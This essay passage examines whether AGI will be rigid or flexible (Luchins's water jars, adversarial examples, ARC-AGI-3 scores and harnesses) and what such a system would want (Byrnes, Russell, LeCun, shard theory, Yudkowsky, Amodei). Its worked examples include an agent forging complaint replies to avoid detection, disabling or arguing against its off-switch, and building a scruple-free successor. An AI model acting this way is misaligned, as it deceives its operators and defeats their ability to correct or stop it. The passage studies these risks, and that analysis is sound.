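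The psychologist Abraham Luchins published a test of this kind for people in 1942. He asked them to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems with the same solution, he gave people jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The method they had practised gives 42. They could get 25 by filling the 28-unit jar and pouring off 3, but many people who had practised the longer method failed to see this. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. A forecaster who reasons from brains should therefore expect some rigidity too.

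A tester could try something similar on the complaints agent. Suppose the agent has learned to close a complaint about a late refund once the payment has gone out. The tester then gives it a complaint in which the payment went to a stranger's account. A rigid agent would close the complaint, while a flexible one would keep it open.

The tester also needs to include changes that shouldn't affect what the agent does. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) recommends comparing changes that preserve the relation a solution depends on with changes that alter it. If the customer has an unusual name and bought a kettle instead of a lamp, a flexible agent still closes the file once the refund arrives. An agent that kept every unfamiliar-looking complaint open would pass the test with the stranger's account without understanding why that complaint should stay open.

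Another approach is to put the agent in a new environment without instructions, such as a records system with unlabelled buttons. A rigid agent presses buttons as if they were in the same places as in its old system, while a flexible one tries a button on one file, sees what changes, and works out what the buttons do before it touches the rest.

Testers can also give the agent evidence midway through a task that its plan has failed. For example, the mail server might report that the first 50 replies all bounced. A rigid agent sends the remaining 3,950 anyway, while a flexible one stops, discovers that it has been copying addresses from the wrong column, and switches columns without rewriting the replies. Kim and Kim count it as stronger evidence of revision when the agent changes the part of its plan that the new information contradicts. An agent that reworded its apology and tried capital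 letters before picking another column might also get the replies delivered, but that would be weaker evidence.

Blind search can look a lot like learning from mistakes. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

Kim and Kim therefore want testers to state how many attempts and how much computation a system had. They accept that search can be a sensible way to solve a problem, but solving a problem that way supports a different claim about the system.

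Because testers can restart an AI agent from the same state, they can put a number on its response to evidence. A simple measure is

responsiveness = P(changes course | relevant evidence) − P(changes course | irrelevant evidence)

If the agent stops in 90 of 100 runs where it learns that its replies bounced, and in 85 of 100 runs where it gets a routine notice about server maintenance, its responsiveness is only 0.05. It tends to stop whatever message it gets. If it stops in 90 of the first set but only 5 of the second, its responsiveness is 0.85.

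### Pandas, cows and Go

Early neural networks did badly on tests like these. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues made image-recognition networks misclassify photographs by altering the photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to label an image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

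Goodfellow's explanation was that many tiny changes add up. If an attacker shifts every input to a unit by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the unit's weighted sum, that sum rises by

ε × Σ|wᵢ|

If an image has 150,000 input values, the average weight size is 0.01, and each value shifts by 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5, though no single value has changed noticeably.

Networks also failed when no one was trying to fool them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes how networks learn rules that work on the usual test data but fail elsewhere. For example, a network may recognise cows partly by the grass they stand on and then miss a cow on a beach.

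Even a highly skilled system can have this problem. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudged. Human players could also learn the trick and win with it. All these systems had simple connected units that learned by adjusting their connections, so those features of a brain are not enough to produce human-like robustness. Testers have to measure whether later networks overcame the weakness.

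### Doctors and practised answers

Jonathan Kim, Anna Podlasek and colleagues applied Luchins's idea to medicine in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025). They wrote mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. Some questions let the test-taker ask for more information instead of deciding.

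Suppose, for example, that a patient breathes through an opening in his neck because surgeons removed his larynx years ago, and his throat has now swollen badly. Doctors usually worry that a patient with such swelling will suffocate unless they pass a tube through his mouth. But the swelling doesn't block this patient's air, and the tube would not reach his lungs.

Physicians answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. The language models, which included OpenAI's o1 and versions of Google's Gemini, did worse and tended to be overconfident. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports a similar weakness on four kinds of clinical inference, where models had the relevant medical knowledge but failed to apply it in context. It attributes this weakness to their architecture and concludes that making models larger won't be enough to fix it.

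The failures are good evidence about the models tested, but the conclusion about architecture goes further than the results. A model can fail because of its design or its training, and a test of answers alone can't distinguish the two. The physicians also got about a third of the mARC-QA questions wrong. o1 is now several generations old. Testing a newer model such as GPT-6.2 Astra on the same questions would be more informative about AGI, provided that the answers were not in its training data.

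### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started an argument about whether reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out their working at length before they answer, can really reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave these models puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

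2ⁿ − 1 moves

so three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

Ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both failed completely when the puzzles exceeded a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, though they had room for more. They still failed on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles when given the algorithm.

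Alex Lawsen replied within days in a paper that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said the paper had started as a joke, but two of its points were serious. First, the models had to print every move, and a long solution would not fit within their token limit. If a move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments in which LLMs read and write), a fifteen-disc solution needs some 328,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Second, models could write a short program to print the moves when Lawsen asked for one.

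He also objected to the scoring of a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The boat held only three people, so some of the larger versions had no solution, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once they removed the impossible crossings, the models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when they could work a few moves at a time. On the same assumption, a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the output limit can't explain this failure.

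The surviving result doesn't support the forecast that AGI will behave like ordinary software. A short conventional program never makes a mistake in the Tower of Hanoi, because it follows the procedure exactly. The reasoning models had the procedure but didn't follow it reliably. That is a weakness, but it is nearly the opposite of algorithmic rigidity, and a person dictating 255 moves would probably make mistakes too.

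### Games without instructions

Shojaee's puzzles came with rules, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can work out the rules for itself. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player sees the grid and has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, but is not told what the keys do or how to win.

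The player therefore has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", and rejected games too similar to existing ones. They also checked that random key presses would rarely complete a level.

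The designers tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation therefore reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, even though a typical person may not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

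A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. For a level that a good human player finishes in h actions and the AI finishes in a actions,

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. Thinking costs nothing, and only moves in the game count. In a game with five levels, the levels carry weights of 1 to 5. Suppose the human needs 20 actions for each level, and the AI takes 20, 40 and 100 on the first three and fails the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.04, so its score for the game is

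(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) / 15 = 10.8%

An AI that finishes all five levels but always takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. An AI can therefore have a fair amount of success and still score low, so comparing these figures with ordinary exam marks can be misleading.

The best results rose quickly during 2026:

| Reported | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
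| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider's adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from a revised edition of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score at launch as 0.37%, for a Gemini model. The standard setup also changed a little between March and July. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, by the time Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, the foundation had rewritten its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and it didn't retest earlier models because of the cost. The new prompt may have contributed to the rise, though it seems unlikely to explain much of a sixtyfold increase.

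### How the earlier models failed

The foundation reviewed 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that often noticed what a key did but failed to see how it could help them win. They also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Breakout or Pong and wasted moves on features that the new games didn't have. This is the Einstellung effect again, with the training data in place of Luchins's practice problems.

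In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for the plan to work anyway. On the second level the player had to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. A tester who had looked only at the first level would have counted the run as a success.

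GPT-5.5, by contrast, produced more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but didn't stick with any of them long enough to make a plan. In a game about mirror images, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. Being ready to abandon a theory is useful only if the system also keeps the theories that the evidence supports.

By July, the best models were playing differently. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for the reflections in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a shorthand for each game to track objects, rules and unfinished plans. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded, but found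 that leading models no longer did once they had grasped how a game worked.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a large language model can be flexible in an unfamiliar situation. If Astra's design is broadly the same as its predecessors', it also counts against the view that the failures of 2025 came from an architecture that could never do better.

Training on similar games could also explain part of the rise. Developers could generate thousands of them, and the private games would then no longer be very new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. No such evidence has come up about Astra, but its score alone can't rule out this kind of training.

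### The same model with a better memory

Both September tests used the same Astra weights but different harnesses, the software that passes observations to the model and moves back to the game. With the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises a long history when space runs out (compaction).

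OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

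A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also struggle. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the tests, accepted part of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out software built for the benchmark.

His distinction matters because the flexibility seen with a harness may come from the people who wrote it, not the model. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the strategy they had built into it happened to suit only the first. OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, provides memory but no advice about how to play.

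Memory greatly improved Astra's score. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter. But memory isn't enough without a capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, even though it was tested on the public games, which the foundation made easier than the private ones.

The flexibility therefore belongs to the model and its memory together, much as Minsky would have expected. A forecaster who asks whether Astra is flexible has to specify the setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Astra had the adapter. For the complaints agent, the relevant part of the setup is whether it still has access to the operators' objection and its own reasons for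 its plan when it chooses its next command.

ARC Prize describes its games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals. Each game has an objective condition for winning. A company's goals for handling complaints are vaguer, and nothing on the screen shows the agent when it has met them. A near-perfect score on the games also leaves almost no room for later models to do better. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Mowshowitz stood by his mixed verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra. If he is right, a model can be skilled at unfamiliar games and still show poor judgment about ordinary requests.

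### Learning that lasts

In ARC-AGI-3, a model carries what it has learned from one level to the next, but its notes are specific to that game. The result shows adaptation within a task, but it doesn't show that a model will get better at its work over months of experience, as a new employee usually does.

An agent with frozen weights can still retain what it learns, for example by keeping a file of lessons for years. Changes to the weights can also be temporary. Some entrants in the foundation's earlier contests used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights for the puzzle it is solving. This helped them reach 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, but a system can discard such an adjustment as soon as it has answered.

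Byrnes doubts that today's LLMs can become real continual learners. He considers a network that learns to imitate a game-playing program that is itself still learning. To keep up once its own weights are frozen, the network would have to reproduce, while calculating each move, all the changes that millions of training steps would have made to the program's weights. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless and that further training of the kind LLMs now receive won't solve the problem.

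The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more everyday objection in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025). He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. No student could play just from reading the instructions, however good they became. People also learn much of what they know at work through practice and couldn't write it down.

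Optimists reply that companies can help the model by saving the agent's notes, giving it a longer working memory, and training the next version on records of its successes and mistakes. Changing the weights after release is also mathematically possible, but companies have practical reasons not to do it. Each customer would need a separate copy, and someone would have to check that the copy hadn't learned anything dangerous.

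Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried a more direct method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and then trained its weights on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem in neural networks, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

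So LLMs can store new knowledge in their weights, but it is uncertain whether they can do so for months without losing what they knew. Byrnes would presumably add that remembering a passage is much easier than acquiring a new skill. Good notes may be enough for a rule such as "never close a file unread", but they are less likely to teach the agent to recognise when a regular customer is joking. A fair trial would have one agent answer complaints for a month, then compare it with a fresh copy that had only the notes. The comparison would use new complaints from the same customers and some old tasks to check what the first agent had forgotten.

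## Separating how a system thinks from what it wants

An agent that answers complaints for a month could get better at helping customers or at making them stop writing in. Either would take flexibility, and what the agent wants determines which it does. "Wants" here refers only to the goal the agent pursues, whether or not it feels anything.

Writers who start from the brain make different forecasts about what an AGI will want. Loosemore reasoned from the way people weigh many soft constraints and expected a considerate machine. Others expect a machine with no ambitions, or one that wouldn't care if everybody died. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which part of the brain an AGI will share.

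### Byrnes's two-part brain

In his introductory series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and takes up about 96% of the brain's volume by his estimate. It starts out knowing practically nothing and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the innate drives, and genes largely determine how it works. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) compares it to a reward function, the part of a reinforcement learning program that scores what happens. In people, the Steering Subsystem scores eating when hungry as good and pain as bad.

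The Steering Subsystem has no concept of office work. An employee's hypothalamus can't distinguish an open complaint from a closed one, though it may react to an angry voice. The Learning Subsystem has to learn what leads to angry voices.

Byrnes thinks people make decisions by model-based reinforcement learning. A learned model of the world predicts what would follow from a plan, and a learned value function estimates how good that would be. If the estimate is high enough, the person carries out the plan, and the rewards that follow correct the estimate. He considers this closer to MuZero than to any LLM. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to plan its moves in chess, Go and video games.

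A standard rule for learning such values is temporal-difference learning. With V(s) for the value of a situation s, r for the reward received on leaving it, s′ for the next situation and η again for the step size,

V(s) ← V(s) + η × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose an employee closes her files without reading them. The next day her boss arrives with a list of them and shouts at her, which her brain scores as −10. All values start at zero and the learning rate η is 0.5, so the boss's arrival now has a value of −5, while closing files still has a value of zero. If she closes files unread again the following week, that leads to a situation worth −5, so the value of closing them falls to −2.5. After a few more rounds, the idea of closing files unread puts her off.

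The model also lets her judge plans she has never tried. If she imagines deleting the list before her boss sees it, the model predicts no shouting, and the value function assigns the plan no penalty.

The value function only approximates the reward, so it can misjudge a new plan. Byrnes expects an AGI that keeps learning to correct most such mistakes as soon as it acts on them. But the correction comes too late if the action is irreversible, such as editing its own reward function. An AGI might also avoid experiences that would change its values, as people refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted.

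### Why he expects it to be ruthless

Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that this design leads to disaster unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He uses "ruthless sociopath ASI" to mean an artificial superintelligence that lies, cheats and steals whenever that serves its aims, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

He starts from what such an AI could do, like founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would practically never achieve that, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. He knows of two explanations that work. An AI can imitate people who already have the skill, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He calls the second consequentialism, and a brain-like AGI would depend on it.

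This kind of search uses any method that works. A desire for someone to be happy becomes a desire to make their happiness as likely as possible, and forcibly drugging them might do that. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

An invented calculation shows how the change about lying could come about. The complaints agent gets 10 points if the operators approve of its work and loses 10 if they catch it cheating. Reading and answering the files costs it 6 points of effort, while forging the replies costs 1. With p for the chance that the operators notice,

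honest work: 10 − 6 = 4

forgery: 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 1 = 9 − 20p

Forgery scores higher whenever p is below 25%. If the operators raise the penalty to 100 points, forgery still scores higher whenever p is below about 4.5%. They can punish only the forgeries they find, so the agent learns to avoid discovery.

Most people would feel bad about forging the replies even if nobody found out, which gives them a further reason not to do it. If that feeling subtracts 8 points, forgery scores at most 1, and honest work scores higher even when p is zero.

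Byrnes attributes such feelings to innate social drives. He imagines watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that queuing gets you ice cream and will join the queue if they want some. An observer with social drives also reacts to Ahmed himself, and feels sorry for him if he looks sad. Byrnes believes that the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. He wants to find out what that code is, and suspects that it rewards or punishes thoughts as well as visible behaviour, as guilt does.

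This part of Byrnes's argument supports the forecast that if developers copy the brain's learning and planning but not its social drives, the system will lack what makes most people considerate. Byrnes thinks there is probably a way to build in such drives. But he doesn't treat the existence of kind people as proof, because kindness might also require growing up with a human body in a human community.

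### Why current models are different

Byrnes agrees with most researchers that the LLMs he has seen are not secretly scheming. He attributes this to pre-training, which turns what a model observes directly into what it does. If people who write "I lost my luggage" often get "sorry" in reply, the model becomes more likely to write "sorry" there too. People have no such direct route from observation to action. They copy others when they want to, so someone may take up skateboarding because a friend does it, or avoid it because an enemy does.

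People who write something kind usually aren't planning to betray the reader. An LLM that imitates them picks up the same habit without being rewarded for it, so its kindness is probably not a way to hide a planned betrayal either.

Byrnes estimates that 99% of an LLM's abilities come from imitation. To illustrate this, he guesses at a model's chance of finding a difficult proof. It is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights and 0.1% after pre-training. Training on human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. One way to compare the stages is to count how many times the probability doubles:

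pre-training: log₂(0.001 / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 doublings

later training: log₂(0.3 / 0.001) ≈ 8 doublings

On these partly made-up figures, pre-training supplies about 95% of the doublings. That supports his point about ability but is less reassuring about honesty. If a pre-trained model forges a reply 0.1% of the time, the same eight doublings would raise that rate to 30%.

Byrnes similarly worries that feedback on how nice a reply looks, though it can remove rude or incoherent behaviour, can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that would end in betrayal if the chance arose. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success by any means, and he thinks it has already made models lie and cheat more. His argument is therefore more reassuring about the LLMs of 2024 than about those of late 2026.

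He expects ruthless superintelligence whether or not it comes from LLMs. He thinks LLMs that keep relying on imitation will never get far beyond what people already know, and that some other design will. If developers do get LLMs further, he thinks they will do it by adding so much consequentialist training that the imitation no longer matters.

His test for getting further is to seal millions of LLMs in a simulated world for thousands of years and see whether they develop new sciences, as people have since 30,000 BC. He thinks LLMs as we know them could never do it. The recently announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it holds up, makes that claim a little harder to believe, though Claude had help producing the proof.

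### What his readers replied

Several people who commented on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought that its argument would wrongly predict that most people are ruthless, since people are consequentialist enough to have built a civilisation. One commenter explained why most people aren't ruthless by social pressure. People are good at spotting fakes, so someone who only pretended to care about a partner would probably fail in the long run. Developers could put far more pressure on an AI, because they can record everything it does, rerun it in altered circumstances and examine its internal activity. All of this raises p in the forgery example.

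Byrnes answered that it is easy to keep two stories straight, as people do when they discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks lying tires people because it upsets them, and that a machine without social drives wouldn't have that problem. If developers trained the AI to remove signs of scheming from its internal activity, they might teach it to hide those signs. He added that natural selection shaped people's reward functions, whereas AI developers normally write a reward function and leave it unchanged. Pressure on the AI's behaviour would then change its tactics but not its drives.

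This last reply is less convincing, because developers also apply a kind of selection. They discard models that behave badly and can change the reward functions that produced them, although they can only do this when somebody notices the bad behaviour.

Another commenter accepted that an AGI would have to keep learning but thought an LLM with a good character would more likely than not keep it. Developers could continue training its character while it learned, and the AI would judge new lessons by the values it already had, as people do. Byrnes replied that an AI that updates itself needs some standard for telling good ideas from bad ones, or its errors will accumulate. After enough updates, he expects that standard to outweigh whatever niceness came from pre-training. But his argument doesn't show that the standard must measure only success, and part of it could measure character, as the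 commenter proposed. Nobody has run an LLM that way for long enough to find out whether that part would last through years of learning.

A more technical objection concerned the value function, the estimate of value that a planner maximises. This function could assign high value to a learned concept such as keeping promises. A planner that exploits errors in its own estimates will make bad plans in ordinary work too, so developers would need to fix this flaw before the planner became useful. The fix might also stop it from finding loopholes in its values.

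This resembles Loosemore's prediction that a system which ignores context about its goals will be bad at everything else, and it has the same weakness. If the agent wrongly believes that a mail server works, it finds out when its replies bounce. But if it wrongly values silent customers over satisfied ones, its plan to silence them can succeed exactly as predicted, and nothing in the outcome corrects the value. Yudkowsky drew this distinction between false beliefs and wrong values in *AGI Ruin* (2022).

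Others doubted that imitation is as limited as Byrnes says, because an AI might learn to imitate how people invent things. Byrnes returned to his doubts about continual learning. He thinks an LLM can imitate what someone knows before or after a month of study, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that carries over to new subjects.

A commenter asked Byrnes what would change his mind. He named three results that would confuse him, though he said that being confused was weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pre-training, used only reinforcement learning from random weights, and got an AI that wasn't a psychopath. He would probably be confused if an AI still behaved decently after its written reasoning stopped resembling any language. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that a pre-trained model would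 practically never reach, however cleverly someone sampled its answers.

### A cortex without ambitions

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the brain research company Numenta, starts from the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He compares the model to a map, which has no goals of its own. A general could use it to surround an army, and a trader could use it to sell cloth. In people, older parts of the brain supply the urges to survive and reproduce. Hawkins infers that an intelligent machine won't have such urges unless somebody builds them in.

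The inference is sound for a model that only makes predictions. But a system that answers complaints for a company has to act, so somebody has to give it a goal. Hawkins accepts that machines will need goals and thinks people can choose safe ones. Byrnes objects that reinforcement learning is part of thinking itself. In his example, a mathematician called Bob tries a proof strategy that fails and becomes less likely to try it on similar problems. According to Byrnes, a cortex without this kind of learning couldn't do much that was useful.

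LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a related argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two go together in our species, where intelligence helped our ancestors gain status. AI didn't evolve that way, so it has no reason to share the drive.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that an AI could resist its operators without any drive to dominate. Suppose the complaints agent gets 1 point for clearing the backlog, and there is a 10% chance that the operators will switch it off before it finishes. It would score 0.9 points on average if it left the switch alone and 1 point if it disabled it. The agent therefore has a reason to disable the switch even though it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish the work once it is off.

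LeCun answered that anyone smart enough to build such a machine would know better than to give it that goal without safeguards. A penalty of 0.2 for disabling the switch would reduce the value of disabling it to 0.8, and the agent would leave the switch alone. But the agent could still gain up to 1 point by persuading the operators not to use the switch. How well LeCun's forecast holds therefore depends on whether designers can foresee the ways around their safeguards.

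LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design with a model of the world, a planner, a fixed module that scores states such as pain and hunger, and a trainable critic that predicts future scores. Byrnes finds nearly the same parts in the brain. Their forecasts differ because LeCun expects engineers to work out what the fixed module should contain, while Byrnes claims that nobody knows how to write one that would keep the AGI from trying to kill everyone.

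### Values from a single lifetime

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner copy another part of how the brain works, the way a person comes to care about things. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), they argue that genes can't directly specify love of family or hatred of injustice, because the genome doesn't determine which brain cells will come to represent family or injustice. It can supply only crude rewards, such as one for sugar. When a baby tastes juice, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the sip. Later the child reaches for juice on seeing it, and later still makes plans to get some. Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for a piece of decision-making that past rewards strengthened and that certain contexts activate.

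The child ends up wanting juice rather than reward. In a separate essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner says the same may hold for AI. People know heroin would be intensely rewarding, and most stay away from it.

Pope and Turner infer that human childhood is good evidence about trained systems, because billions of people have come to care about things in the world through learning and crude rewards. An agent rewarded for solving customers' problems might likewise come to care about solving them, and turn down a chance to forge the replies.

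Byrnes could answer that the human rewards weren't so crude. If he is right about innate social drives, children get a reward for pleasing people they admire and a penalty for hurting a friend, and an AI gets neither unless somebody supplies them. He points out that when some psychologists tried to teach psychopaths to care about others, the psychopaths got better at faking empathy. Psychopaths also learn within a lifetime, so such learning isn't enough by itself to make someone care.

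Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo replies that many simple habits can combine into a consequentialist agent. An AI that began with a modest habit of helping customers might therefore end up with a single plan to help them, along with the ruthlessness that Byrnes expects of such plans. Shard theory explains how an agent could acquire decent values, but it explains less about what happens to those values as the agent gets better at planning.

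### Ice cream and natural selection

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares base their analogy on natural selection, the process that produced the brain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treat selection as a kind of training that favoured genes which spread, but the people it produced don't aim to spread their genes. They use contraception, and they like ice cream, which didn't exist when their ancestors' tastes evolved. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted that people would like frozen sugar and fat. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that developers can't use what they train an AI to do to predict what it will want, and that what it wants is very unlikely to be compatible with human survival.

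In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope objects that natural selection is a poor model of AI training because it acts on genes and can't directly reward a particular decision. He argues that people learn their values during their own lives, and that this learning is what resembles AI training. Selection couldn't quickly change human behavior when contraception appeared, whereas developers who see a model do something unwanted can retrain it within days.

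Byrnes takes a position between them. Evolution shaped people's drives, and those drives shaped their desires, so something could go wrong at either step. He expects AGI developers to write the drives themselves, which leaves only the second step. He calls that "probably better" but still has no reward function he would trust.

Human desires are more predictable from evolution than the ice cream example suggests. An observer who knew what selection favours would have predicted hunger, lust and love of one's children fairly well. The surprises came when circumstances changed and people could get the taste or the pleasure without the reproductive benefit. This suggests that a trained system should want roughly the right things in familiar conditions but could want very wrong things in new ones. That is a serious problem for an AGI, which would change its own circumstances more than anything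 before it, but it doesn't show that the system's goals will be entirely alien.

### Amodei's personas

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. The essay describes a common argument that AI will inevitably seek power because developers train it on many kinds of task, power helps with nearly all of them, and the AI therefore learns to seek power in general. Amodei objects that this argument assumes an AI with a single narrow goal that it pursues "in a clean, consequentialist manner".

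He thinks Anthropic's research suggests that models are psychologically more complicated. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they train on. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. This is close to Pope and Turner's view, except that human writing has the role they give to childhood.

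In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz accused Amodei of attacking a straw man and quoted a reply from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky said that writers use a machine that wants only paperclips to keep the explanation simple, and that a machine that wants a hundred things would be just as dangerous. His point holds for the complaints agent. If it values satisfied customers, low costs and quick replies, more computing power would help with all three, so having several goals gives it no reason to stop at its share.

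A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, called the accusation false and pointed to Amodei's own words. Amodei had questioned the assumptions that the AI has one goal and that it reasons purely from consequences. Yudkowsky's reply addresses the number of goals but doesn't show that the AI will choose every action by its expected results. A coding agent might understand the argument that seizing more computers would help it finish a program, find no flaw in it, and still go on writing the program because its training shaped it to do that.

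Mowshowitz expects such dispositions to fade. He sees the psychological complexity of current models as a way of coping with their limitations, and thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act optimally, as he says people do when they become advanced enough in a narrow field. But a chess master can stop making sentimental moves and still love her children. Her skill removes habits that make her lose, and there is no obvious reason why it should remove values that don't. Fierce competition between AIs could remove such values if the AIs that kept them lost.

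Byrnes separates preferences about how the future turns out from preferences about what happens along the way. He thinks a superintelligence will have some preferences about the future, because ambitious projects require them, but could have both kinds. For example, an AI that wants its user to end up with power might lock him up while it collects power on his behalf, but one that wants him to hold power throughout would have to leave him in charge.

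A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* doubted that an AI's scruples about its own conduct would last. An AI that refuses to commit murder might build a successor without that scruple, much as someone who can't bear to touch insects is happy to let another person pick them up. Byrnes replied that our sense of responsibility usually covers such indirect acts, since someone who builds a robot to murder you is still a bad friend. He wasn't sure, though, that an AI would still accept this idea after examining it closely.

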